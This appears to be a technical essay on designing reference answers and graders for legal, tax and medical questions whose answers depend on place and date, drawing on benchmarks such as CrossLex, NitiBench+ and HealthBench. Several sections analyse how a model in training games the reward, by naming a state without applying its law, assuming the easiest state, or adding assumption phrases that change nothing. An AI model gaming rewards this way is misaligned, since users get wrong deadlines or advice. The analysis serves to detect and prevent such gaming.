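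This gives every exam question one correct answer, but Franklin is fictional, and the deadline for returning a real tenant's deposit depends on the state. NCBE's *UBE Local Components* lists 41 jurisdictions that use the shared exam, and 15 of them, including New York and Texas, also require candidates to complete a separate component on local law before admission.

The convention can also get lost when someone reuses the questions. Zheng and colleagues note that older multiple-choice bar questions are part of a public training set, so models may have learned from them. A model trained on such questions without the exam's instructions could learn to answer from general principles, which are not the actual law of any state, whenever the user names no state.

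Tax tests often supply the law itself. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced SARA, a test whose questions come with rules from the US tax code and can only be answered correctly by referring to them. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that SARA contains 376 hand-written cases and nine sections of the code that were edited to be "self-contained and unambiguous". *LegalBench* (2023), a larger collection of legal tests that includes SARA, notes that some of SARA's questions specify which provision to apply.

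A reference answer written this way stays correct even when Congress changes the tax code, because it only has to match the text supplied with the question. Such questions are good training for applying a statute the model is given, but they give it no practice in working out whether that statute is current or is the right one for the user.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) instead supplies every figure needed to complete the tax returns of 51 invented taxpayers, all filing for 2024. To avoid state tax, it uses only federal returns, such as those of people in Florida or Texas, which don't tax income. Bock and colleagues tested only models whose training data ran into 2025, so that all of them would have access to the 2024 rules. The best of these models, now more than a year old, got fewer than a third of the returns exactly right. Because the questions included the necessary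 context, Bock and colleagues could trace the failures to misused tax tables, arithmetic errors and misread eligibility rules. If the questions had left out the year or the filing status, nobody could have separated those mistakes from wrong guesses about the taxpayer.

### What complete questions don't teach

A model trained only on complete questions isn't trained to notice when a fact is missing, and real users leave facts out. A tenant may see no reason to mention which state she lives in, and a patient may not realise that his kidney function matters to a question about blood pressure.

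The training reward won't show the problem. Suppose the model has learned all three deadlines and earns a training reward of 1.0 on questions that name the state. Suppose also that 40% of users in each state don't name theirs (an invented figure), that the model has no account data, and that it answers 21 days when it doesn't know the state. It is then right for everyone who names a state and for the Californians who don't, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of users. The other 20% get the wrong deadline.

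If every training question is complete, asking for more information never earns a reward, and the model may stop asking even when it would help. For example, a response that asks which state the user is in when the question already names it contains no deadline and rightly scores 0. Training a model to ask requires questions that leave out a needed fact and a reward for identifying what is missing.

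If training questions mention a personal fact such as pregnancy only when it changes the answer, the model can learn to react to the word instead of considering whether a patient might be pregnant. A woman who doesn't mention that she is pregnant then gets the standard advice about lisinopril. Developers can make the cue less reliable by including facts that don't affect the answer, as a real patient would, but this still doesn't teach the model to consider facts that nobody has mentioned.

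So writing the context into the questions is best for teaching a model the law of each place, and the developer should keep some of the original, incomplete questions in training. Their reference answers must give the correct answer for each context, not just one.

### Repeating the place and applying the familiar rule

When a question names the context, a model can also game the reward by repeating that context without applying it. For example, a user asks about the deposit on a flat in Texas, and the model replies that "under Texas law" the landlord has 21 days to return it. The answer seems to fit the user's situation, but 21 days is California's deadline.

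A grader that checks only the deadline gives this response 0. The problem arises when a rubric gives separate credit for mentioning Texas. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the 30-day deadline, 3 for saying that the landlord must itemize deductions, and 2 for identifying Texas law. A response that names Texas and mentions the itemized list but gives the deadline as 21 days earns 5 of the 10 points, or 0.5.

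Now suppose the model rarely gets the Texas deadline right. In a group of eight responses, all eight say 21 days and mention the itemized list, and four of them also name Texas. Those four earn 0.5 and the others 0.3. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives the responses that name Texas an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This trains the model to say "Texas" without teaching it anything about Texas law.

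Penalising the wrong deadline doesn't fix this. PRBench allows negative weights, so a developer could deduct 5 points from any response that gives 21 days. But all eight responses would lose the same amount and earn 0 or −0.2, which leaves the advantages at exactly +1 and −1. Merging the two criteria into one, worth 7 points for giving 30 days as the Texas deadline, works better. All eight responses then earn 0.3, so none of them changes the model. When a response does give the right deadline, it scores higher than those that don't.

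Rubric writers may not think to merge the criteria, because the usual advice is to keep them separate. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, required each criterion to cover exactly one aspect of the response. That makes grading easier, but a response is useful to the tenant only if it both names a state and gives that state's deadline.

The arithmetic predicts this behaviour, but an experiment in which a model learned it would be stronger evidence. Curran and colleagues found many wrong answers about Sydney even though their prompts named the city, but those answers didn't necessarily give the Los Angeles rule. TaxCalcBench has a clearer case of the same mistake, though it didn't involve training on a reward. In one run, a model calculating a health insurance credit had the correct tax year, 2024, and used the federal poverty line published that year, $15,060. The credit for 2024 uses the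 line published in 2023, which was $14,580.

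## Writing a reference that holds an answer for each context

Naming the state in every question gives each one a single correct answer, but real users often leave the state out. For incomplete questions, the developer can replace the single reference answer with a table of branches. Each branch pairs a context with its correct answer, and the grader compares a response only with the branch for the user's context.

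Suppose the grader in the running example can now read the user's state from the same account data as the model. The model's reward then rises with each state deadline it learns, just as when the question names the state. If neither has access to the state, the table still contains every correct answer, but the developer has to decide separately what kind of response to reward.

### What a branch contains

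*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a legal benchmark from records of this kind. The benchmark covers 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, each under the law of China, California and Germany. Each issue has a rule record for each jurisdiction, with a short summary of the rule, the conclusion it should lead to, and the legal authorities that support it.

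One of their examples is a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. The answer to the deposit question also depends on the jurisdiction.

| State | Rule summary | Conclusion | Authority | A fact that changes the answer |
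|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Landlord returns the deposit and itemizes deductions after the tenant leaves | 21 days | Civil Code, section 1950.5(h)(1) | Unfinished repairs allow an estimate first |
| Texas | Landlord refunds the deposit after the tenant surrenders the premises | 30 days | Property Code, section 92.103 | No written forwarding address |
| New York | Landlord returns the deposit and itemizes deductions after the tenant leaves | 14 days | General Obligations Law, section 7-108 | Rent-controlled unit |

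The grader mainly needs the conclusion. The summary helps it recognize a correct answer that is worded differently, and the cited authority lets a reviewer check the branch without repeating the research.

The last column is an addition to the rule record, but Yang and colleagues handle such facts in a similar way. For each issue, they list the facts that can vary and give each combination its own conclusion in each jurisdiction, which may differ from the usual one. For example, if a Texas tenant hasn't given a forwarding address in writing, "30 days" is incomplete, because the landlord doesn't have to return the money yet. That situation needs its own branch rather than a note in the margin, because a grader that looks up "Texas" and finds "30 days" will mark the better answer wrong.

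### From records to questions

Yang and colleagues turned each issue into seven sets of facts, 385 in all. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions from the facts and the records, including wrong options that swap the rules of two jurisdictions or apply one rule too widely. The facts never mention a country, so that they don't reveal whose law applies.

Three other models answered each question without seeing the stored answer. A question was kept only if all three chose the same answer and cited authorities that matched the record. Two legally trained reviewers, assigned to jurisdictions they knew, then independently checked each remaining question and settled disagreements by going back to the official sources. This left 6,149 questions. All questions about the same facts went into the same portion of the data, so a model can't be tested on a story it was trained on.

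The three-model check is an inexpensive way to catch badly written questions, but it also removes questions that are hard for current models. This is a problem for a training reward, because a model that is weak on the law of New South Wales has most to learn from the questions that three models would answer differently. A developer who copies this procedure should send the rejected questions to a lawyer instead of discarding them.

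### Correct conclusions in the wrong places

The benchmark has three tasks. In the single-jurisdiction task, the question names one jurisdiction and the model picks the conclusion. In the joint task, each option gives a conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option that is right for all of them. In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction. The table shows the percentage of questions that selected models got completely right.

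| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can choose the right set of conclusions and still fail to attach each one to its jurisdiction. This could happen with the deposit question if someone knows that the three deadlines are 14, 21 and 30 days but not which state has which. If the wrong options are "21 days in all three states" and "60 days in Texas", they can rule both out and choose correctly. If they have to match the deadlines to the states by guessing, they have a one in six chance of getting all three right. This can only partly explain the finding, because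 some of the benchmark's wrong options swap the rules between jurisdictions.

The size of the gap also looks suspicious for some models. GPT-5.6 matched China correctly 47.6% of the time, California 46.6% and Germany 50.7%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right on about 11% of questions, but the actual figure was 43.7%. It mostly got everything right or nearly everything wrong, which looks more like trouble with the task's format than confusion between two legal systems. The benchmark also only includes questions on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer, so it is odd that their successors fail more than half of the matching questions. Llama's results look more like ordinary confusion. It was right about California 77.8% of the time and about China 42.4%, and it got all three right about as often as independent mistakes would predict.

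The reference has to store each answer with the place it applies to. If the developer stores only the list "14, 21, 30", a response that swaps the New York and Texas deadlines will still contain every item on the list.

Yang and colleagues also score citations. A response scores 0 if its conclusion is wrong and otherwise receives its citation F1, which combines the share of the response's citations that are in the record with the share of the record's authorities that the response cites. If the record lists two authorities and a response cites one of them and nothing else, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Scoring citations this way lowers GPT-5.6's result on the single-jurisdiction task from 99.6% to 59.8%.

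A developer could reward citations in the same way, but if the list of authorities is incomplete, a response that cites another valid authority would lose points, which is the old problem on a smaller scale. It may be better to use the authorities to check the branch, and to reward citations only when the list is complete.

### Law that changes after the answer is written

The rule record in CrossLex has no dates. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how much dates matter in Thai law. It compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts with the law on September 1, 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed or disappeared. For the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, the figure was 67.1%.

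In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model's answer based on today's text is that the sister should get the money, which would be right for a similar death now but was wrong in the 2014 case.

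Akarajaradwong and colleagues turned 1,670 decisions into questions and gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the day of the decision and once in the current version. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale used for Thai bar exams. Where the law hadn't changed, scores with the two versions were within 0.01 points of each other. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points where a section had changed and by 0.79 points where the section no longer existed.

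These losses are small on a scale of 10, partly because an amendment often leaves the verdict unchanged. On questions about amended law, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time with the old text and 57.6% with the new text. For a deadline or a tax threshold, however, any change to the number makes the old answer wrong.

It also matters whether an amendment changed the relevant rule or only the wording. On the 428 questions where it changed the rule, reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points. On the 331 where it changed only the wording, reading the current text did not lower scores. The length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the rule. One amendment to the bankruptcy act removed a good-faith buyer's protection by replacing a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to one of them. Software can detect that a statute has changed, but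 a person has to read the amendment to tell whether the rule changed.

Checking only section numbers misses most of the problem. On questions where the rule had changed, the models' citation F1 fell by only 0.04, because they still cited the right section but in the wrong version. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that, of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their answers, but only 9 fully record which version. None of them grades a model on the version.

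### A dated record for the standard deduction

Each branch of the reference needs a start date, an end date and a dated source. A single pair of dates isn't always enough. For example, a law of July 2025 raised the US standard deduction for the whole of 2025, so the record has to separate the tax year the rule covers from the period in which an adviser should have given that answer.

| Tax year covered | Answer for a single filer | Right answer from | Right answer until | Source |
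|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $15,000 | October 22, 2024 | July 3, 2025 | IRS announcement of October 2024 |
| 2025 | $15,750 | July 4, 2025 | No end date | One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act |

The grader uses the first row for a question dated March 2025 and the second row for a question about the same tax year dated October 2026.

If the developer had recorded only January 1, 2025 as the start date for the new amount, the grader would mark the adviser's March 2025 answer of $15,000 wrong. If the developer had recorded only July 4, 2025, the grader might treat $15,000 as the rule for the first half of the year and give somebody filing a 2025 return now the old amount or a mixture of the two.

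When a law changes retroactively, the developer should keep the old branch but end it on the day before the new law, then add a second branch that covers the same period. This also protects against a mistake in reusing old conversations. A March 2025 chat that says $15,000 was correct at the time, but if the developer removes the date and trains on it, the model learns a figure that is now wrong.

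Some end dates are known from the start. The extra deduction for people aged 65 or older ends after 2028, so whoever writes its branch can record 2028 as the last tax year right away. Congress might extend the deduction, but a branch that expires too early does less harm than one that never expires.

The record should also name the event whose date decides which version of the law applies. If a state shortened its deposit deadline, a tenant who had moved out the week before might still fall under the old rule, depending on what the new law said about existing cases. Some of the Thai decisions apply a statute that was no longer in force on the day of the ruling. A grader that always used the date of the question would choose the wrong branch in such cases.

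### Outdated medical knowledge

Medical advice changes too. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed the medical consensus, and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. But *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that when questions named a past year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on past guidelines as on current ones. The two results are compatible if models have learned many recommendations but not the years they belong to. Training on dated questions, each graded against the reference's branch for that date, would address that gap.

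Models can fail to fully apply a new guideline even when they are given it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations and gave 14 models the updated text. One small model recognized the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully applied it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20.1 percentage points. A rubric that gives credit for mentioning the new guideline will therefore pass many responses that still contain old advice. The branch should include what changed and list the old recommendation as an error.

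Sometimes a guideline drops a recommendation without replacing it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the European Association of Urology's 2025 guideline dropped the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the withdrawal of its US approval for urothelial cancer. Because a US decision can end a recommendation for European patients, whoever maintains the European branch of the reference needs to follow sources outside Europe too.

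### HealthBench

Medical references are usually rubrics, and the best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned.

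Two of HealthBench's seven themes deal with context. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe them in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, which tests their own company's medical assistant. The global health theme covers whether a response adapts to local resources, customs and diseases. The context-seeking theme covers whether the model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. GPT-4.1 scored lowest on context-seeking, at 0.377, and next lowest on global health and structured data tasks, both at 0.398. Its overall score was 0.479.

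Even when a theme rewards adapting to local conditions, its criteria may not suit the user's location, because each criterion can only contain the local facts its author had in mind. *GAPS* (2025) makes the related criticism that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. In CrossLex's terms, the branches have conclusions but no authorities. A reviewer in another country therefore can't easily tell whether a criterion reflects worldwide evidence, one country's guideline or one doctor's habit.

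Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, asked a language model how much of HealthBench would work in Japan. The model judged 82.1% of the conversations directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. Under one criterion, a response about diet for a person with diabetes had to recommend foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, so a response that recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) failed. Another criterion concerned short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid that is available only on prescription in Japan.

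The 39.1% probably overstates the problem. The paper's counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so each label seems to apply to a whole rubric. One American phone number among eleven criteria would be enough to put a rubric in the "needs adjustment" group. Also, no Japanese clinician checked the labels.

### A Japanese version

A later project, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), did involve clinicians. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, for patients in Japan, then graded the same responses with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation of the originals. When a criterion's text had changed, the verdict flipped 17.7% of the time. Some of this is noise, since regrading with identical criteria flipped 7.3% of verdicts, but the rate was 25.5% for criteria adapted specifically to Japan.

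The clearest example is a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated criterion, worth 9 points, still required Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses from 18 models met it. When the criterion was changed to require 119, Japan's ambulance number, 48 of the 54 met it. The original criterion was correct for a user in Brazil, but whoever translated the conversation hadn't updated the answer.

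The models' overall ranking barely changed between the two versions, and the average score rose by only 0.027. That might reassure someone comparing models, but much less someone training one with a method such as GRPO. If seven responses in a group of eight give 119 and one gives a Brazilian number, that one scores 9 points higher than the others, and training pushes the model towards giving people in Japan the number of an ambulance service in Brazil.

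To adapt the criteria, a language model with web search drafted each change and cited Japanese sources, and a specialist physician accepted, rewrote or deleted each draft. The specialists adopted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two more physicians then reviewed the result independently and approved 93.6% of the criteria without comment.

The mistakes that got past the specialist were mostly problems of structure, accuracy or weighting, and only five criteria still contained foreign assumptions. Those five were hard to spot because each used a Japanese term. One kind of mistake was to substitute the name of a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. The model was better at adding material than removing it, and it left the physicians to split criteria, delete duplicates and change weights.

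More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench and had nothing to do with Japan. One rubric awarded 7 points for telling the patient to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, because several physicians had written criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Another deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions.

Instead of adapting a foreign rubric, developers can write a new one. *ClinConsensus* did this for China, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. This avoids inheriting another country's assumptions, but it requires writing and maintaining 75,000 criteria.

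HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, came out in 2026 and tests conversations with clinicians instead of the general public. *MDIA* (2026) reports that it has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations across 50 countries and 26 specialties. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that physicians again wrote a separate rubric for each case, and that the scoring now adjusts for length. *MDIA* also found that the standard evaluation code gives the model only the user's last message, so in the 115 tasks where the user writes more than once, the model may never see facts that the rubric requires it to use.

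### Conflicting guidelines in one country

Knowing the place and date doesn't always narrow the reference to one answer. American family doctors and cardiologists, for example, have different blood-pressure targets. The simplest solution is to record the authority as part of the context, along with the country and date. If a patient asks what her cardiologist is aiming for, the grader uses the cardiologists' branch. If she just asks what her target should be, the reference answer combines both branches.

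The reference needs a limit on branches, or every dissenting opinion would get one. One reasonable rule is to include a body only if doctors or courts in that place follow it. The developer should also check that the disagreement is real, because a guideline may differ from the older edition it replaced even though both come from the same authority.

HealthBench Professional gives a rough idea of how often this comes up. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with authoritative guidelines. After setting aside 150 non-clinical criteria, it found support for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Another 67 concerned something the guideline didn't mention, 28 contradicted the guideline, and 9 concerned points on which, according to the guideline, consensus or evidence was lacking. A contradiction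 could be a mistake, or the physician could have been following a different guideline, and nobody can tell which without a stored source.

### Who may write a branch

The person who approves a branch should be qualified in the place it covers. A lawyer in Los Angeles can find the Texas statute but may not know that a missing forwarding address matters. Yang et al. and JHealthBench-L both used locally qualified reviewers and had two people check each item independently.

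There is less agreement about who should write the first draft. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that on one benchmark, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made automatic judges about 27% more accurate. But the Japanese physicians kept most of what a model had drafted. Their model started from a physician's rubric and had to cite a source for each change, which probably explains much of the difference. A model can reasonably draft the New York branch from an approved Texas one if it quotes the statute, but an expert should first decide what the answer needs to contain.

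### Upkeep and retirement

References go out of date slowly in some fields. The original NitiBench used Thai statutes as they stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part were out of date. Its smaller tax part avoided this by including only recent rulings that matched the current code, but that left it with 50 questions.

That rate allows a rough estimate of the yearly work. Suppose a developer has 200 legal questions, each with a branch for every one of the 50 states, and each branch has one citation. Checking all 10,000 branches for five minutes each would take 833 hours a year. If software monitors the cited sections and 1.15% of them change each year, a lawyer has 115 branches to review, which takes about 58 hours at half an hour each. The question count and times are invented, and American state law may change faster than Thai codes. Tax figures that change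 every year need review on a fixed date each year instead.

Someone who watches only the cited section will also miss changes made elsewhere. A court can reinterpret a statute without changing its text, and a new law can override an old one. Each branch therefore needs a date for its next full review, even if the cited section hasn't changed.

When a source changes, the developer should suspend the branch until someone has read the new text. That may mean a few weeks without training on the branch, which is better than rewarding the model for answers that are now wrong. If the rule has changed, the developer gives the old branch an end date and keeps it in the table for questions about the past. If only the wording or numbering has changed, as happened with California's deposit deadline, the developer keeps the answer and corrects the citation.

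Retiring the whole question makes sense when no branch can be verified. Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed every question whose main citations they couldn't trace to a dated text. The Japanese team dropped a request to translate English into French because no version would have tested anything about Japan. Test questions also need retiring if they leak, since a model may have trained on the answers, so NitiBench+ keeps 500 questions unpublished for testing and another 672 in reserve.

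## Rewarding answers that state their assumptions

If a tenant hasn't said where she lives, the developer can let the model assume a state, as long as the answer includes that assumption. A grader can check "Assuming you rent in Texas, your landlord has 30 days" against Texas law, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it.

### How the grader works

The grader finds the sentence where the response names a context, looks up the branch for that context, and compares the answer with only that branch.

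| Response to the deposit question | Branch the grader uses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming Texas, 30 days | Texas | 1 |
| Assuming Texas, 21 days | Texas | 0 |
| Assuming US law, 21 days | None, because the states differ | 0 |
| 21 days, with no assumption | None | 0 |
| Assuming Ohio, 30 days | None, because nobody has written one | Left out of training |

The Ohio response may well be correct. A reward of 0 would train the model to avoid every state the developer hasn't covered, while a reward of 1 would train it to choose states where nobody can check the answer. Leaving the response out of the group is safer, because training then neither encourages nor discourages it. If such responses are common, the developer should ask a lawyer to write an Ohio branch.

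The grader should accept a context only if the response names it in plain words. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied which country's rules models apply when the user doesn't name a country. They counted a response as American if it mentioned a US institution such as the IRS. That is sensible for an audit, but a tenant who reads about "section 92.103 of the Property Code" may not realise that the answer is for Texas.

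*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar grader for ambiguous questions. A language model receives an answer and one interpretation of the question, then scores from 0 to 10 how correctly and completely the answer deals with that interpretation. The prompt tells it to penalize omissions heavily and to check that the answer adds nothing irrelevant. That grader is given the interpretation, whereas the grader here takes the assumption from the response, so the answering model chooses which question it is graded on. No published training run seems to reward stated assumptions in this way, so what follows relies on argument and arithmetic.

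### Why a developer might want it

With a single reference of 21 days, the three correct responses to a Texan scored lower than the five wrong ones. If each response also names its state, the three that say "Texas, 30 days" and the five that say "California, 21 days" all earn 1. Every advantage is then zero, so training no longer penalises the right answer, but doesn't favour it either.

The user gets an answer without sending a second message. The developer doesn't need to simulate a conversation and can check the answer as easily as if the question had named the state.

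Stating the assumption also lets users see when an answer doesn't apply to them. Models often apply one country's rules without being asked to. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses used US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses used China's. These prompts were bare phrases rather than real requests for help, but *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions from real users and also found a US-centred default among the most common failings. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated guidance that applied US rules to Canadians. Starting the guidance with "this assumes you file in the United States" might have prevented some of that. Wang and Suresh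 recommend that models either ask for the user's location or state the scope of the answer.

### Whether readers notice

A stated assumption only protects people who read it, realise that it's wrong for them and do something about it. No published experiment seems to measure how many people do all three.

The closest research is on what makes people trust an answer. In the first study of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers watched people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer objective questions. The researchers identified explanations, sources and internal inconsistencies as features likely to affect how much people relied on a response. They then designed a controlled experiment around these features, which did not include stated assumptions.

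The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose a model tells everyone "21 days", which is the wrong deadline for half the users in the running example. If it adds "assuming you rent in California" and 60% of the Texans and New Yorkers therefore disregard the answer (an invented figure), 20% of all users still follow the wrong rule. If only 20% of them disregard it, 40% of all users follow the wrong rule, not much better than the 50% who would if the model didn't state its assumption.

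Researchers could easily test whether readers take a stated assumption into account. They could give tenants in Texas the answer for California, stating the assumption at the top for some, at the bottom for others and not at all for the rest, then ask when they would complain to the landlord. Until someone runs this test, developers shouldn't treat a clearly labelled answer for the wrong state as equal to an answer for the right one.

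### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes a guideline on making assumptions and asking clarifying questions. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing information in the context or in trusted sources before asking the user. It should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear.

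Two of the examples show when OpenAI wants the model to assume a context and when it wants the model to ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. Asking which one first counts as a violation. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", the model should ask which team, unless it has a reason to pick one, such as a stored note that the user follows the San Francisco Giants. A response that names the San Francisco Giants and gives their roster without such a reason counts as a violation, but a grader that only checked for a named context would accept it.

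Whether an answer to the deposit question should assume a state may depend on how much a wrong assumption would harm the reader. A tenant who is just curious loses little from a wrong assumption that she can correct, so the Rochester example fits. A New York landlord who follows California's deadline can lose the right to keep any of the deposit, which makes a guess much harder to defend. In its guidance on uncertainty, OpenAI also ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer. If "assuming California, 21 days" counts as a hedged wrong answer for a reader in Texas, giving it a reward of 1 contradicts that ranking.

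That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The first was mainly about teenagers. The second clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions the guideline on assumptions, but both refer to other small edits.

The guideline describes target behaviour but doesn't specify a reward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec deliberately leaves out training methods, and that cues in a conversation can override guidelines of this kind. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec on 87% of their test prompts. They used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause on average, and their results by section don't give a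 separate figure for the guideline on assumptions.

### Assuming the easiest state

If the model can choose which state to assume, it can choose the one for which its answers are most accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives the right deadline 95% of the time for California, 80% for Texas and 70% for New York. Suppose also that every message contains a clue to the user's state, such as "my flat in Austin", and that the model can identify the state from it. The share of users in each state is the same as before.

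A model that always assumes California earns 0.95, because the grader only ever uses the California branch. A model that follows the clues earns

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.855

Training therefore favours ignoring the clues. In a group of eight responses to the tenant in Austin, four might assume California and four Texas. Suppose all four California responses are right, but only three of the Texas responses are. Under GRPO, each of the seven correct responses gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The California responses average +0.38 and the Texas responses average −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to assume California when a tenant in Austin asks.

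The same thing can happen with dates. Someone asks in October 2026 for the standard deduction, and the model replies, "Assuming you mean 2024, $14,600 for a single filer." The figure is correct, and a model trained mostly on older text may be most accurate for that year, but hardly anyone asking in October 2026 wants the 2024 figure.

The developer can fix this by storing each user's real state with the question, hidden from the model, and requiring the answer's assumption to match it.

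| What the model does | Reward without the match | Reward with the match |
|---|---|---|
| Always assumes California | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Follows the clues | 0.855 | 0.855 |

If a model always assumes California, it now gets credit only on questions from Californians, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A model that follows the clues scores the same as before, because its assumption was already right.

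### When the message holds no clue

Suppose the only information in the message is that a tenant has moved out. The model can't tell where she lives, so it can match the stored state only by luck. Assuming California earns 0.475, assuming Texas earns 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, and assuming New York earns 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model therefore earns the most by assuming California every time, which the match was supposed to prevent. A correct answer labelled as Texas law earns 0 whenever the stored state is California or New York, which is 70% of the time.

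One substitute is to grade each answer under the law of the state it assumes, then correct for how easy that state is by subtracting the model's current accuracy there instead of the group's average. For Texas, where accuracy is 80%, a correct answer scores +0.20 and a wrong one −0.80. For California, where it is 95%, the scores are +0.05 and −0.95. Scores for each state average zero, so the model gains nothing by switching to an easier state, but a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. The developer has to keep remeasuring the accuracies, because otherwise a state where the model has recently improved will average above zero and the model will be rewarded for assuming it.

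This correction leaves the choice of state to chance or habit, so a Californian could be given New York's deadline. A developer who wants a predictable default can choose one state for messages that give no clue about location, and give credit only to responses that say they assume that state and get its deadline right. With California as the default, half the users will still get the wrong deadline, so asking for the state or listing the deadlines may be better where a mistake would do serious harm.

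Either way, the developer has to know which messages contain a clue. Several lawyers or models can try to infer the user's state from each message without seeing the stored state. The developer requires the match if they agree on the right state, and otherwise uses one of the substitutes. If 40% of users give no clue, as in the earlier invented example, a model that follows clues and otherwise assumes California gives 0.6 × 0.855 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 70% of users their own state's deadline, compared with 47.5% for a model that always assumes California.

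### Assumptions that change nothing

A model may also learn to add an assumption as a stock phrase. Under the rules above, "This assumes standard rental law applies" gets no reward because it matches no branch. But "assuming California law" does match one, even if the model would have written "21 days" whichever state it named.

Developers can test whether a stated assumption affects the answer by changing it. The developer keeps the user's message, replaces "California" with "Texas" in the response's opening sentence, deletes everything after that sentence and has the model regenerate the rest. The deadline should change from 21 days to 30. If it stays at 21, the assumption had no effect on the answer. The model may be repeating a stock phrase, or it may not have learned the Texas rule and be giving California's instead. A reply of "45 days" suggests that the model used the assumption but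 hasn't learned the Texas rule, which calls for more training on questions that name Texas.

Some swaps should not change the answer. Replacing San Diego with Los Angeles doesn't change the deposit deadline, and replacing California with Texas doesn't change the federal standard deduction. Without such cases, a model could pass by changing its answer whenever the place changes.

This check works only when the assumption comes before the answer. A model writes its response in order, so in "21 days, assuming you're in California", the stated assumption can't have influenced the answer unless the model had already chosen California in its reasoning. When the answer comes first, the developer can instead put a different state in the user's message and run the whole question again. Each check requires generating at least part of an extra response, but checking a sample may be enough.

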